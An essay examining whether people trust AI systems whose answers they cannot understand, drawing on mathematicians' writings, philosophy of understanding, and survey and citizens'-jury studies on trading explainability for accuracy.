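# Wanting to understand and accepting answers: people's trust in AI systems they cannot follow

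## The argument that people want understanding and not only answers

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems often produce correct results that their users cannot follow. A program may spot a disease in a scan or prove a theorem without giving users any way to see why the result is right. According to one well-known argument, people who ask questions want to understand, so a machine that gives only answers will leave them dissatisfied and therefore wary of it. If that is correct, it affects how quickly hospitals, laboratories and ordinary users adopt AI, and how much supervision they insist on. The best-known statements of this idea come from mathematicians, and the earliest was made decades before modern AI existed.

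### Three statements of the idea

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, put a motto at the front of his 1962 textbook *Numerical Methods for Scientists and Engineers*: "The purpose of computing is insight, not numbers." He wrote the book for people who expected to use the large digital computers of the day. MacTutor, a history-of-mathematics archive, reprints parts of early reviews in *Extracts from Reviews of Books by Richard Hamming*. In one, George Forsythe remarked that mathematicians hardly needed the motto but programmers did. In another, Mario Juncosa agreed with it except for work such as computing engineering design data, where the user wants the numbers themselves. He added that users under pressure to deliver early answers seldom had time to reflect.

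Hamming's phrase is famous, but what he meant by insight is not entirely clear. Philip J. Davis (1998), in *Richard Hamming*, had the impression that Hamming gave a different interpretation each time someone asked. Davis also described Hamming's general outlook as practical, holding that if a piece of mathematics works in the real world, there is little point in asking why in the philosopher's sense. By insight, Hamming probably meant only a sense of what a computation reveals about the problem at hand.

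The topologist William Thurston made a stronger claim in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). He described people new to computers who use them to do on a large scale what they might have done by hand on a small scale. They might print a table of the first 10,000 primes, then find that they didn't want it. Thurston wrote that such people usually want understanding, not a collection of answers. A reader can go through all 10,000 correct entries without learning why primes become rarer as the numbers grow. He thought the same of research mathematics, and measured its success by whether it helps people "understand and think more clearly and effectively".

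Thurston wrote his essay to answer an attack, which readers often forget, as Harriss and Stange (2026) point out in *Mathematical Illustration*. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised mathematics that relies on intuition before there is a full proof, and had called one of his results "a roadblock rather than an inspiration". In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they praised his essay but warned that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be very careful about extrapolating from his own experience to the needs of others. What Thurston wanted from a proof may likewise be a poor guide to what most people want from an answer.

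The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz warned in a short essay, "The End of Insight", that proofs were becoming more complex and more dependent on enormous computations, so that even when people can find out what is true, they are "less and less able to understand why". He wrote it for Edge's *What Is Your Dangerous Idea?* (2006), a collection of ideas that contributors considered dangerous because they might be true. In a column of the same title, the science writer John Horgan quotes this passage and Strogatz's forecast that the problem would spread from mathematics to physics, and later to biology and the social sciences. Strogatz feared that this would lead to a new authoritarianism, based on science rather than politics or religious dogma, in which people would accept findings because an authority had issued them.

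Strogatz connected the desire for understanding to trust, which Hamming's motto and Thurston's example don't address, in his *New York Times* essay *One Giant Step for a Chess-Playing Machine* (2018). He wrote about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. In a hundred games against Stockfish, the reigning computer champion, it won 28 and drew 72. It appeared to have found principles of chess that no person knew, but it couldn't explain them. Strogatz argued that because nobody knows why such algorithms work, nobody knows whether they deserve trust. Since people want insight as well as answers, he expected this to be "a source of tension" between people and computers from then on.

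### Answers, understanding, trust and reliance

The argument uses a few ordinary words in fairly exact senses, which an example can clarify. A gardener finds brown patches on her tomato plants' leaves. She photographs them with her phone, and an app identifies late blight.

An *answer* here means a result given without the reasons that would let the recipient see why it is correct. The diagnosis "late blight" is an answer in this sense, even if it is accurate. Everyday usage is looser, because a good answer in conversation often includes its reasons.

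*Understanding*, or insight, means grasping why something is so. People show it by explaining why, saying what would change under different conditions, and handling new cases. The gardener understands the diagnosis if she knows that blight spreads in cool, wet weather, would suspect something else after a dry month, and realises that her potatoes are in danger too. Understanding comes in degrees and takes several forms. Thurston listed seven ways to think about the derivative in calculus, including the slope of a tangent, a speed, and the best straight-line approximation near a point. He remembered learning each as something new and then working to reconcile it with the others.

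A *learned system* is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data or feedback, not from rules its makers wrote. The app's makers trained it to recognise blight using a large number of labelled photographs, and they may be no more able than the gardener to say what in her picture determined its answer.

*Trust* means being ready to depend on a source without checking everything it produces. The gardener trusts the app if she is ready to act on its diagnosis without sending a leaf to a laboratory.

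*Reliance* is acting on a source's output, with or without trust. A gardener relies on an app when she pulls up her tomato plants because it diagnosed blight. She may doubt the diagnosis and still pull them up, since tomato plants are cheap and blight spreads quickly. She may also believe the diagnosis and do nothing about it. An observer can see reliance, but has to ask about trust or infer it.

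### The argument, step by step

With these terms the argument takes four lines, of which the last is the conclusion.

1. People who ask a question often want to understand why the answer holds.
2. Learned systems often give answers from which people cannot get that understanding.
3. People trust a source less when it leaves them without understanding.
4. So people will adopt opaque systems, whose steps from input to output they cannot know or survey, more slowly, and will watch them more closely.

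It is plausible that people often want understanding and not only answers, but they don't always want it. Juncosa's engineer, who needs design data, is content with numbers, and so is anyone who looks up a train time. The case is stronger for mathematics. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) recounts a thought experiment that Rav published in 1999, in which mathematicians can consult an oracle that rules on the truth of any mathematical statement. Anyone who wanted only answers should welcome the oracle. Rav thought it would doom mathematics, because mathematicians invent their concepts and methods while looking for proofs, and with the oracle they would stop looking. But Rav, Thurston and Strogatz all wrote about mathematics, where explaining things is a large part of the job. Experiments are needed to find out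 whether patients or drivers want the same.

Eureqa, a program that Hod Lipson and Michael Schmidt built at Cornell, was an early case of a computer giving an answer without a reason. Farhad Manjoo's *Robot Invasion* (Slate, 2011) describes how it starts with random equations, keeps those that fit the data slightly better than the rest, recombines them, and repeats this billions of times. From measurements of a bacterial cell, Eureqa produced an elegant equation that also tended to hold in new experiments. The scientists had no idea why the equation worked, and Schmidt compared the experience to consulting an oracle.

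Very little about Eureqa was hidden, however. Its search procedure was simple enough to describe in a sentence, and anyone could read the equation it produced. But the scientists did not know what in the cell made the equation hold. A person can therefore fail to understand the world, the machine, or both. The gardener may not know why her plants have blight, and she may not know why the app gave that diagnosis. Learning one does not necessarily explain the other.

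The claim about learned systems may also go out of date. Lipson was already working on a way for the program to express its findings in concepts people had taught it. But he expected it to eventually reach laws that no person could grasp, and explaining those would be like "trying to explain Shakespeare to a dog". Strogatz imagined a successor to AlphaZero whose proofs would show people why theorems are true, followed by a time when machines were too fast for anyone to keep up.

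The argument depends most on premise 3, which has the least support. People can want a reason for a claim without doubting it, as mathematicians' own accounts show. Thurston thought the controversy over the 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about the theorem or the proof. Strogatz agreed that mathematicians already believed the result and were annoyed because the proof did not show them why it was true. In *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, written after the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Srivastava (2026) similarly writes that people can learn from a machine-made proof *that* a statement is true, but to know *why*, someone still has to rethink the subject until the result looks natural. None of these accounts describes a lack of understanding leading to disbelief. The four-colour case is admittedly a weak test of trust in computers,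 since people who already believed the theorem did not need to trust the machine to go on believing it.

The most likely link between wanting reasons and losing trust is that understanding lets people catch mistakes. A gardener who knows that blight needs damp weather can question a diagnosis of blight after a drought. Without that knowledge, the gardener would have to treat every diagnosis alike. If people sense that they can no longer check answers in this way, they have a reason to withhold trust. Alternatively, they may resent a source that gives them no reasons, however reliable it is, in which case a good track record would do little to win them over.

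The conclusion also needs further assumptions. Adoption depends on price, speed, competition and employers' orders as well as on trust, and people can rely on a system they do not trust. Slow adoption and close supervision are also separate outcomes, since a hospital could install a system in a month and have a doctor review every result. The introduction to a recent episode of Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*, Strogatz's podcast, makes a similar point about supervision, that what people can trust a language model to do and how closely they need to supervise it depend on whether it reasons or only produces text that looks like reasoning. This point concerns what people *ought* to find out before they relax, and does not predict what they will do.

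### Whether people do distrust, and whether they should

The argument can be read as a descriptive claim, that people trust a source less when it leaves them without understanding, or as a normative claim, that they should. Neither claim implies the other, but Strogatz moves between them within a few lines, from not knowing whether algorithms deserve trust to predicting tension.

Suppose independent testers have compared the gardener's app with laboratory results on thousands of photographs from gardens like hers, and it was almost always right. She knows this, but the app gives no reasons, so she ignores it and loses the crop. She trusts the app less because she cannot understand its answer, as the descriptive reading predicts, but this is a mistake. Now suppose instead that nobody has tested the app, and she follows it happily because it has been right twice. She should trust it less, but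 she does not. A whole population could make either mistake.

In *Opinion 84*, the mathematician Doron Zeilberger (2007) grants that many mathematicians are uneasy with computer proofs, but he tells them to get over it. He argues that even before computers, mathematics had grown too complicated for anyone to follow the proof of every theorem they used. Mathematicians treated theorems that experts had approved as black boxes, which was fair as long as they understood what a theorem stated and when it applied. No mathematician who learns that a two-hundred-digit number is composite asks to see the working. Zeilberger wants people to give up line-by-line understanding of proofs and settle for understanding the algorithm that produced them, or even the algorithm that produced that algorithm. Because programs have bugs, he asks for "lots of quality-control tests" rather than blind trust.

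Strogatz's own essay partly supports Zeilberger. In its last part, people listen to a machine so advanced that they cannot understand why it is always right, but they can still check its predictions against experiments. A long run of confirmed predictions is a good reason to trust a source even if nobody can explain its success, so people may be able to know whether to trust an algorithm without knowing why it works. The fear in Strogatz's 2006 essay is harder to answer with test results. Even if an oracle were always right, people would still depend on an authority whose reasons they could not examine, and someone might object to that while accepting that everything the oracle said was true.

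### Two rival predictions

Even if people want understanding, they may accept answers and stop asking why. Strogatz himself suggested that people might not mind lacking insight if a machine cured every disease, and noted that humans had managed without much of it for most of their history. Horgan goes further and doubts that science ever put insight first. He argues that science has always been more about power than understanding, and that physicists who could make no sense of quantum mechanics still built devices with it. Hamming's motto can also be read as evidence that people settle for answers. He repeated it throughout a long textbook, presumably because people who had got their numbers tended to stop there.

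The other possibility is that people will keep wanting reasons but be satisfied with bad ones. Psychologists use the term "illusion of understanding" for someone's belief that they understand a thing better than they do. AlphaZero did not explain its moves, but a language model will produce a fluent explanation for almost anything on request, and that explanation may have little to do with how it reached the answer. Srivastava warns of machines generating arguments that "merely sound right". Harriss and Stange quote the Leiden Declaration, a statement on the values of mathematics signed by thousands of mathematicians, which similarly warns that automated techniques can produce plausible arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs. If experts have this difficulty in the field with the strictest standards of argument, people without expertise are unlikely to do better with the explanations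 they get from a language model.

If people stop asking why, they should choose a more accurate system over a more intelligible one when they cannot have both, ignore freely available explanations, and check a system's answers less as they get used to it. Evidence that people give up money, time or accuracy to get reasons would count against this prediction. If people settle for explanations that only seem to explain, then adding an explanation should make them accept wrong answers about as readily as right ones, and should make them more confident without making them better at predicting what the system will do next. Evidence that explanations help people reject bad advice would count against this second prediction.

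One experiment could in principle test all three possibilities. Researchers would give three groups of gardeners the same blight app. The first group would see only the diagnosis, the second would also see the real reasons for it, and the third would see the diagnosis with a sentence of padding, such as "the leaf shows features typical of blight". If the original argument is right, only the real reasons should raise trust. If people have stopped asking why, all three groups should trust the app about equally. If a seeming explanation is enough, the padding should raise trust about as much as the real reasons. The results could easily be different for an app that diagnoses tumours.

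## What understanding adds to a correct answer

A gardener who sees the real reasons for her app's correct diagnosis may still not understand it. If the app lists dark, water-soaked patches with pale edges as its grounds for late blight, she can repeat this to a neighbour without any idea why blight produces such patches. Philosophers disagree about what she lacks, whether she can gain it by being told, and why it is worth having.

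### Knowing why without understanding why

Duncan Pritchard, who works on the theory of knowledge, uses a house fire to illustrate the gap between knowing why something happened and understanding why. A family comes home to find their house burnt down. The young son asks the fire officer why, and the officer tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire. The boy believes him but has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Pritchard concludes that the boy knows why his house burnt down, because an expert correctly told him, but does not understand why.

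The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* follows the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig in separating several uses of the word "understand." Someone who says "I understand that the meeting is at two" usually claims only to know it. Understanding *why* is another use, and it is the kind of understanding the boy lacks. Philosophers also speak of "objectual" understanding, the grasp of a whole subject, such as the Roman economy or chess.

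Pritchard thinks a person can also understand something without knowing it. Suppose the street is full of people dressed as fire officers on their way to a party, and the father happens to ask the only real one. He could easily have asked an impostor, and on many accounts of knowledge this luck means that he does not know the cause. Yet he has the right explanation and sees how it works, so Pritchard thinks he understands. This claim has more opponents. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, argues that luck that destroys knowledge destroys understanding too, though the boy's case does not depend on this dispute.

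Alison Hills has given the most widely used account of what the boy would need. In her view a person who understands why something is so has a set of abilities, and arithmetic shows them clearly. Take the fact that 7,362 is a multiple of nine. A schoolchild who asks why may hear that it is because the digits add up to 18, which is itself a multiple of nine. That is true, but it leaves the child about where the fire officer left the boy. The fuller reason is that 10 is 9 + 1, 100 is 99 + 1 and 1,000 is 999 + 1, so that

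7,362 = (7 × 999) + (3 × 99) + (6 × 9) + (7 + 3 + 6 + 2).

The first three terms are multiples of nine whatever the digits are. The number is therefore a multiple of nine exactly when the sum of its digits is.

According to Hills, someone who understands why adding the digits tests for divisibility by nine can follow another person's explanation and give it in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reason and supply the reason for the conclusion, and she can do both in similar cases. She can see that the test also works for three, because 9, 99 and 999 are multiples of three, but fails for seven, because 9 is not a multiple of seven. In base eight, where the numeral 10 stands for eight, she can work out that adding the digits is a test for seven, since eight is 7 + 1. A child who has only memorised the rule will answer every ordinary question about nine correctly but won't be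 able to work out the test in base eight.

The changed cases also bear on whether people can tell that they understand. Grimm quotes Linda Zagzebski's claim that understanding is "a type of conscious transparency", meaning that a person may know something without knowing that she knows it, but cannot understand it without being aware that she does. The claim is safer if it means only that people who understand are aware of it, not that everyone who feels that they understand is right. Otherwise there could be no illusion of understanding, yet the child with the memorised rule may sincerely feel that she sees why it works until someone mentions base eight.

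### Whether understanding can be passed on by telling

Hills and others use this account in a four-step argument that speakers cannot pass on understanding in the way they can pass on a fact.

1. A reliable speaker can give a hearer knowledge just by telling, if the hearer has good grounds for trust.
2. To understand why something is so, the hearer must grasp for herself how the reason leads to the result.
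3. Telling does not by itself produce that grasp.
4. So an oracle that tells people only true things can give them knowledge and leave them without understanding.

Few philosophers dispute that people gain knowledge by being told things, which is the only way anyone knows their own date of birth. *Passages of Proof*, an essay on unconventional proofs, holds that even in mathematics the word of a competent mathematician gives knowledge, although it is no proof. It is less clear that a machine can give knowledge this way, because it may have no beliefs and so no knowledge to pass on. In an example from Jennifer Lackey, a schoolteacher rejects the theory of evolution for religious reasons but teaches it accurately because that is her job. Her pupils plausibly come to know things about evolution that she does not believe. If so, what matters is whether the source's statements are reliable, and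 a machine without beliefs can still give knowledge.

The claim about the hearer's own grasp is more contested. Kareem Khalifa holds that to understand why something is so is to know a correct explanation of it, and that the abilities on Hills's list are no more than those a person uses in coming to know that explanation. Paulina Sliwa likewise argues that knowledge is both necessary and sufficient for understanding. On this kind of view, the boy knows one link in a chain but not the others: that damaged wires can overheat, that hot wires can set wood alight, and that the wood was close by. If someone tells him these, he will gain more knowledge and so understand. Emily Sullivan gives the view some support in *Understanding: Not Know-How*. She accepts that understanding involves constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions, but argues that ordinary knowledge of facts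 takes the same cognitive abilities, and that these differ from practical know-how, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle.

A puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895 suggests that more facts are not always enough. His tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but declines to draw the conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if those premises are true then the conclusion is true. The tortoise still doesn't draw the conclusion, so Achilles has to add another premise, and so on without end. A pupil could be in the same position with the proof about nine. She could accept every line, and accept her teacher's word that each line follows from the one before, without seeing that it does. At some point she has to make an inference, which is different from accepting another statement.

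Khalifa and Sullivan can accept this, since a person cannot know much without making inferences. The two sides then disagree only about whether the ability to infer is part of knowledge or an addition to it, which makes little difference to someone consulting an oracle. Both agree that the boy needs much more than the sentence he heard.

Easy cases suggest that telling someone an explanation can sometimes produce understanding. A passenger asks why her train is late, and the guard says that a tree has fallen across the line. She understands at once, and can say that the train would have been on time without the tree and that a landslide would have had the same effect. One sentence was enough because she already knew how trains and trees behave. Defenders of the testimony argument will say that the guard supplied one fact and the passenger worked out the rest herself. Zagzebski similarly allows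 that a good teacher, though unable to give a student understanding directly, can recreate the conditions in which the student is likely to reach it.

That description is sensible, but it weakens the argument. Nobody can hand over the ability to swim, but instructors reliably teach people to swim. The argument is convincing for bare answers on subjects the hearer knows little about, and much less so for a patient explanation of something close to what she already knows. The further an oracle's answers go beyond what people could have worked out themselves, the more often it will leave them without understanding.

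### Rav's oracle

In *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999), Yehuda Rav imagines an oracle that he thought would doom mathematics, a computer sold under the name PYTHIAGORA that answers only "true" or "false". Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, points out that this goes against the known limits of decidability, since logicians had shown in the 1930s that no program can settle every mathematical question. One of them, Kurt Gödel, nevertheless considered a weaker version in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) quotes. If the work of finding a proof grew only in proportion to the proof's length, or to the square of its length, then a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions "could be completely replaced by a machine". Rav wanted to know how much of mathematics consists of yes-or-no questions.

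*Why Do We Prove Theorems?* imagines PYTHIAGORA, a machine that can tell mathematicians whether any conjecture is true. Its author, Rav, thought that knowing a theorem is true was the smaller part of what a proof provides. Proofs also contain methods, constructions, distinctions between concepts and links between problems, and a mathematician who learns only that a theorem is true gets none of these. Rav therefore treats proofs as the place where mathematicians keep their knowledge, and theorems mainly as tags for finding it. Even a faulty proof can lead to new concepts. In 1847, Gabriel Lamé announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem which assumed that certain generalised whole numbers break down into primes in only one way. Ernst Kummer had already found that they do not always do so, and the study of that failure grew into a large part of modern number theory. If Lamé had had PYTHIAGORA,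 he would have learned that the theorem was true and moved on to something else. Weatherall and Wolfson add that much of the most important work lies in finding good definitions, and PYTHIAGORA can only answer questions that somebody already has the concepts to ask.

It is less clear whether mathematicians would stop looking for proofs, as Rav feared. Once a theorem has been proved, they know it is true, just as they would if an oracle had told them. Yet they often prove it again in other ways, and *Re-proving theorems, and the trouble with incorrect proofs of true statements* (2013), a post on a philosophy of mathematics blog, takes this habit as a sign that they care mostly about proofs. The habit supports Rav's view of the value of proofs but counts against his prediction, because mathematicians who re-prove theorems they don't doubt might also keep looking for proofs after PYTHIAGORA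 had given an answer. PYTHIAGORA might still cause a different kind of loss, by taking away the money and prizes that now go to whoever settles a question first.

A mathematician could also use PYTHIAGORA to get a formal proof of any statement that has one. Whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a million symbols is a mathematical question, so the machine can answer it. If the answer is "true", she can ask whether such a proof exists whose first symbol comes from the first half of the alphabet, and keep halving. With an alphabet of 32 symbols, five questions fix each symbol, and five million are enough for the whole proof. This would not have satisfied Rav, who distinguished ordinary proofs from formal derivations. According to Weatherall and Wolfson, he reasoned that a derivation separates the symbols from what they are about, so the reader is no longer thinking about groups or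 surfaces, only moving marks according to rules. Even with a full formal proof, a mathematician would therefore still lack an argument that helps her think about the mathematics.

### An oracle that explains, converses or makes mistakes

Suppose the oracle gives its reasons without the five million questions. Enayat observes that present AI systems already do more than Rav's machine here, since they suggest intermediate steps, build large parts of proofs and offer alternative explanations. He asks what mathematics becomes when proofs arrive at the touch of a button and there is no group of people to ask "how did you come up with that?" Reasons help only if the recipient can use them. In *Explanation-Gödel and Plausibility-Gödel*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentions theorems that arguably have a proof but no convincing explanation, such as the four-colour theorem and Thomas Hales's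 theorem on the densest way to stack spheres. Every proof of either that he knew of needed a massive computer enumeration of cases. He notes that others think an explanation can always be extracted from a proof with enough time and effort. If they are right, people could extract an explanation from the oracle's reasons, but they would have to do that work themselves. Otherwise, some true statements have no explanation for an oracle to give.

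An oracle that also answers follow-up questions is close to a tutor. The boy can ask how wires get hot, then why hot wires burn wood, and keep asking until he reaches something he knows from experience. This avoids most of the testimony argument, since each reply can be as small a step as the train guard's. But he has to want to ask, and he has to draw some conclusions himself. If he asks the oracle about every changed case, he will answer all of Hills's questions correctly, but only while the oracle is there.

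One way to find out what a person has gained from using an AI is to see what they can explain or do without it. Shintani (2026), in *AI to Learn 2.0*, calls this the "capability residual" and collects several studies that measured something like it. High-school students who practised mathematics with a general-purpose AI interface did better during practice than students without it, but worse in a later exam taken without help. Undergraduates who studied physics with an AI tutor built for those lessons scored higher on a test straight afterwards than students in an active-learning class. The studies differed in subject, students and tests, so the contrast is only suggestive. It fits the idea that conversation with a machine can produce understanding if the learner has to do part of the work, but can otherwise become a substitute for understanding.

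When an AI system is sometimes wrong, its track record may not show whether to trust it in a particular case. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) illustrate this in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* with a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient. The model scores 95% on a diagnostic benchmark, but the doctor wants to know how it does on patients like this one. Which patients are relevantly similar depends on what is causing the illness, which is what she is asking the model. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that she needs to know whether the *model* understands the disease. The example also shows the value of her own understanding, which would let her check whether the proposed diagnosis fits the rest of what she knows about the patient.

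How much a user's understanding helps depends on how accurate the oracle is. If it gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong, a user who accepts everything makes 50 mistakes. A second user understands the subject well enough to reject 40 of the 50 wrong answers, but also rejects 2% of the 950 right ones, which is 19, so she makes 29 mistakes. If she rejected 10% of the right answers, she would make 105 mistakes and would have done better to accept everything. If only one answer in 1,000 were wrong, rejecting just 2% of the right answers would lead to about 20 mistakes, while accepting everything would lead to one. Partial understanding can therefore be valuable with a mediocre oracle but harmful with an excellent one, at least if the user acts on her doubts immediately instead of using them as a reason to look further.

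### Three reasons to want understanding

Plato raised an early version of this problem in the *Meno*, where Socrates asks why knowledge is worth more than true opinion, since a traveller with a true opinion about the road to Larissa gets there just as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* explains his answer that knowledge is tied down. A traveller who knows the way keeps going when the road seems at first to lead in the wrong direction, while one with only a true opinion may lose confidence and turn back. An oracle that is always right and always within reach removes this advantage, because a worried traveller can ask again. We can test the reasons for valuing understanding in the same way, by asking whether they still hold when such an oracle is available.

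One reason to want understanding as well as a correct answer is that understanding extends to new cases. The child who sees why the rule for nine works can handle base eight without further help. With a perfect oracle she could ask about base eight instead, but she would have to think of asking. An oracle can replace the ability to answer new questions more easily than the ability to think of them. In the tomato example, a gardener who does not understand blight may never wonder about her potatoes. Shintani gives a scientific example, a model of molecules binding to one another, in which two different sets of binding and unbinding rates can predict exactly the same amount bound once the reaction has settled. A researcher who understands that the settled amount depends only on the ratio of the two rates will realise that she should measure earlier, while the reaction is still under way. Someone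 who only asked a perfect oracle for the settled amount would keep receiving correct numbers and never learn that there were two possibilities to tell apart.

Another reason is that understanding reveals errors. Clerks used to check multiplication with the same fact about nine. To check that 34 × 57 is 1,938, they added up the digits of each number until one digit remained, which gives 7 and 3. They multiplied these to get 21, which reduces to 3, and 1,938 also reduces to 3. If a clerk had written 1,948, it would have reduced to 4, and the mismatch would have revealed the mistake. Anyone can follow this procedure, but someone who understands it also knows that it will miss some errors, such as writing 1,983, because swapping digits doesn't change their sum. A perfect oracle makes no such slips, so most of this value disappears, but understanding can still reveal the user's own errors. As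 Shintani remarks, a correct calculation can answer a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask, and the oracle's accuracy cannot prevent that.

Finally, understanding is worth having for its own sake, a view several philosophers defend on different grounds. Kvanvig argues that knowledge is worth no more than the true belief and other elements that make it up, whereas understanding has further value because it involves grasping how a body of information fits together. A list of correct answers, however long, does not amount to that grasp. Zagzebski seems to value understanding partly because the person is conscious of the structure of what they understand. Pritchard regards understanding as an achievement that people owe to their own ability, whereas the fire officer deserves most of the credit for the boy's knowledge. Working something out would still be worthwhile if an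 oracle could give the answer, just as climbing a mountain is still worthwhile when there is a cable car.

Catherine Elgin holds that understanding can rest on statements that are strictly false. For example, physicists explain the pressure of a gas by treating its molecules as points that take up no space and do not attract one another. A perfect oracle would say that molecules do take up space, but a student who threw out the simple model for that reason would understand gases less well. If Elgin is right, even a complete collection of true answers could leave out some of what people need in order to understand.

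This third value, the value of understanding for its own sake, is the most likely to remain if a perfect oracle could give us every answer. But its defenders rely heavily on intuitions about examples, and those intuitions vary. Hardly anyone would spend an afternoon working out why the grains of sand on a beach lie exactly as they do, which suggests that the value depends on the subject. Some philosophers hold that only true belief is valuable for its own sake, and that understanding is valuable because it brings many true beliefs. On their view, an oracle that gave us the same beliefs would provide most of the same value. Even if understanding is valuable for its own sake, other things can matter more, and a patient who had to choose between a cure and an explanation of her illness would be right to take the cure.

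### Understanding as skill

So far, understanding has meant grasping why things are so. Michael Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (2025), defends another kind, which a person shows by using something well. He traces the idea to Plato's *technê*, the mastery of a craft. Other philosophers have mostly set it aside. Khalifa, for instance, admits in a footnote that someone can understand how to play the guitar, but says this understanding is clearly not explanatory.

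Stuart argues that understanding takes more than being able to do something. People with normal sight can see what is in front of them, but they did nothing to earn this ability, and someone with slightly sharper eyes does not understand more of the world. He compares seeing more detail to standing in an archive, which is not the same as understanding history. By contrast, a radiologist who can spot a tumour in an X-ray learned to do so through deliberate practice, has some control over how she does it, and could teach it. Stuart's definition of understanding therefore requires skills that help a person achieve her aims with a thing and that she is responsible for having. In science, he adds, developing those skills must also be praiseworthy.

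John Bengson, who gave pragmatic understanding its name, holds that a skilled person has it only if she also grasps her method intellectually and sees how each step leads to the next. Stuart replies that this intellectual grasp often comes after the skill. He cites a four-year study in which ecologists acquired many of their skills before anyone had made the methods explicit. Someone has to master a new method by trial and error before anyone can write down its steps, and it would be odd to say that this person understood nothing.

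On this account, people can gain understanding from a system whose workings they cannot follow. Stuart does not think that any current or near-future algorithm has pragmatic understanding itself, but he thinks scientists can increase their own by using one as a tool or collaborator. They would gain little of it from Rav's oracle, because typing in a question and reading "true" takes almost no skill. A tool that is awkward and sometimes wrong takes more skill to use. A radiologist who has worked with an imperfect program for years may have learned which harmless shadows it tends to mark as tumours and which scans to check again herself. She may be very good at this and still be unable to explain why the program makes those mistakes.

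## Whether people choose understanding over accuracy

Understanding can be worth having even if people would give up little to get it. A patient might say in a survey that medical software should give reasons for its answers, then choose a more accurate program that doesn't, and leave an explanation unread when she gets one. Researchers have studied all three kinds of behaviour. Their results bear on the argument about trust, which assumes that people often want to know why an answer holds and that they trust a source less when they can't find out.

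### When explanations cost nothing

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,475 people in seven studies about how much they value interpretability, the degree to which people can find out how a system reaches its outputs. In the first study, 170 Americans read descriptions of 20 real uses of AI and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for the system to be explainable "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not clearly differ between AI that made the decision and AI that only advised a person.

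Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons rated the importance of an explanation at 3.70 and 3.68 on average. In both countries, high-stakes uses scored about 1.5 points higher than low-stakes uses. But high-stakes uses such as parole differ in many ways from low-stakes uses such as a photo album, and almost every AI that allocated something scarce also had high stakes. To separate the effects of stakes and scarcity, Nussberger and colleagues wrote four versions of each of five cases and showed them to 84 people. In the vaccine case, an AI decides who gets a flu vaccine, the flu is either mild or deadly, and the vaccine is either plentiful or very limited. Across the five cases, high stakes raised the importance of an explanation by 0.85 points and scarcity independently raised it by 0.49.

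People seem to want explanations for more than catching mistakes. Another 261 Americans rated systems that were right 60, 70, 80 or 90% of the time. They cared slightly less about explanations from the more accurate systems, but the average rating never fell below 3.72. If they wanted explanations only to catch mistakes, their interest should have fallen much more, although a system that is right 90% of the time still gets one decision in ten wrong.

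A more recent survey, in *Position* (2026), gave similar results. When the systems were equally accurate, people often preferred one that reasons as humans do, though few cared how an AI predicts the weather or schedules a meeting. Most rated accuracy as essential, and over half rated truthful explanations of the AI's decision process as essential or very desirable.

### When explanations cost accuracy

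Nussberger and colleagues then had 112 Americans choose between accuracy and explainability on a slider. One end was a "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" AI, and the other was a "not at all accurate" but "completely explainable" one. The average score was −0.36, where zero meant no preference and negative scores meant a preference for accuracy.

The vaccine case illustrates how the preference changed, though the numbers here are averages across all five cases. High stakes, such as a deadly flu, moved the slider 0.42 towards accuracy, and scarcity moved it 0.30. The two effects did not interact, so adding them gives a rough average for each version. People were close to zero when the flu was mild and vaccine was plentiful, at about −0.30 when only the vaccine was scarce, and at about −0.42 when only the flu was deadly. When the flu was deadly and vaccine was scarce, they were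 at about −0.72, so they were most willing to give up an explanation in the conditions where they had rated it most important.

These results are compatible, because people rating importance can rate everything higher. A deadly flu makes them care more about the reasons for a decision, and even more about avoiding a wrong one. In a larger study, 1,344 Americans each saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity. They also preferred accuracy (−0.32 on average), but stakes and scarcity had much smaller effects. People seem to respond to these conditions mainly when they can compare them.

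Many answers must have favoured explanation over accuracy, because the reported test results imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 in both studies, roughly four times the average. This is surprising, since a vaccine system that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well people understand it. Participants may not have taken the ends of the slider literally, and they did not have to live with their choice. Nussberger and colleagues also concede that they defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive.

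Citizens' juries give people more time to think. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two juries of 18 people each, which met in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. Over five days, the jurors heard and questioned expert witnesses and discussed four scenarios. In each scenario, they chose between three systems, the most accurate of which gave no explanation. The table shows how the jurors voted.

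| Scenario | Full explanation, less accurate than human experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were not comfortable with letting machines make more decisions without human intervention as the machines became more accurate. Yet large majorities chose the system that gave no explanations in both medical scenarios. One group compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". Jurors saw more use for explanations outside medicine. A rejected job applicant could use them to do better next time, and people could use them to find and challenge bias in the criminal justice system.

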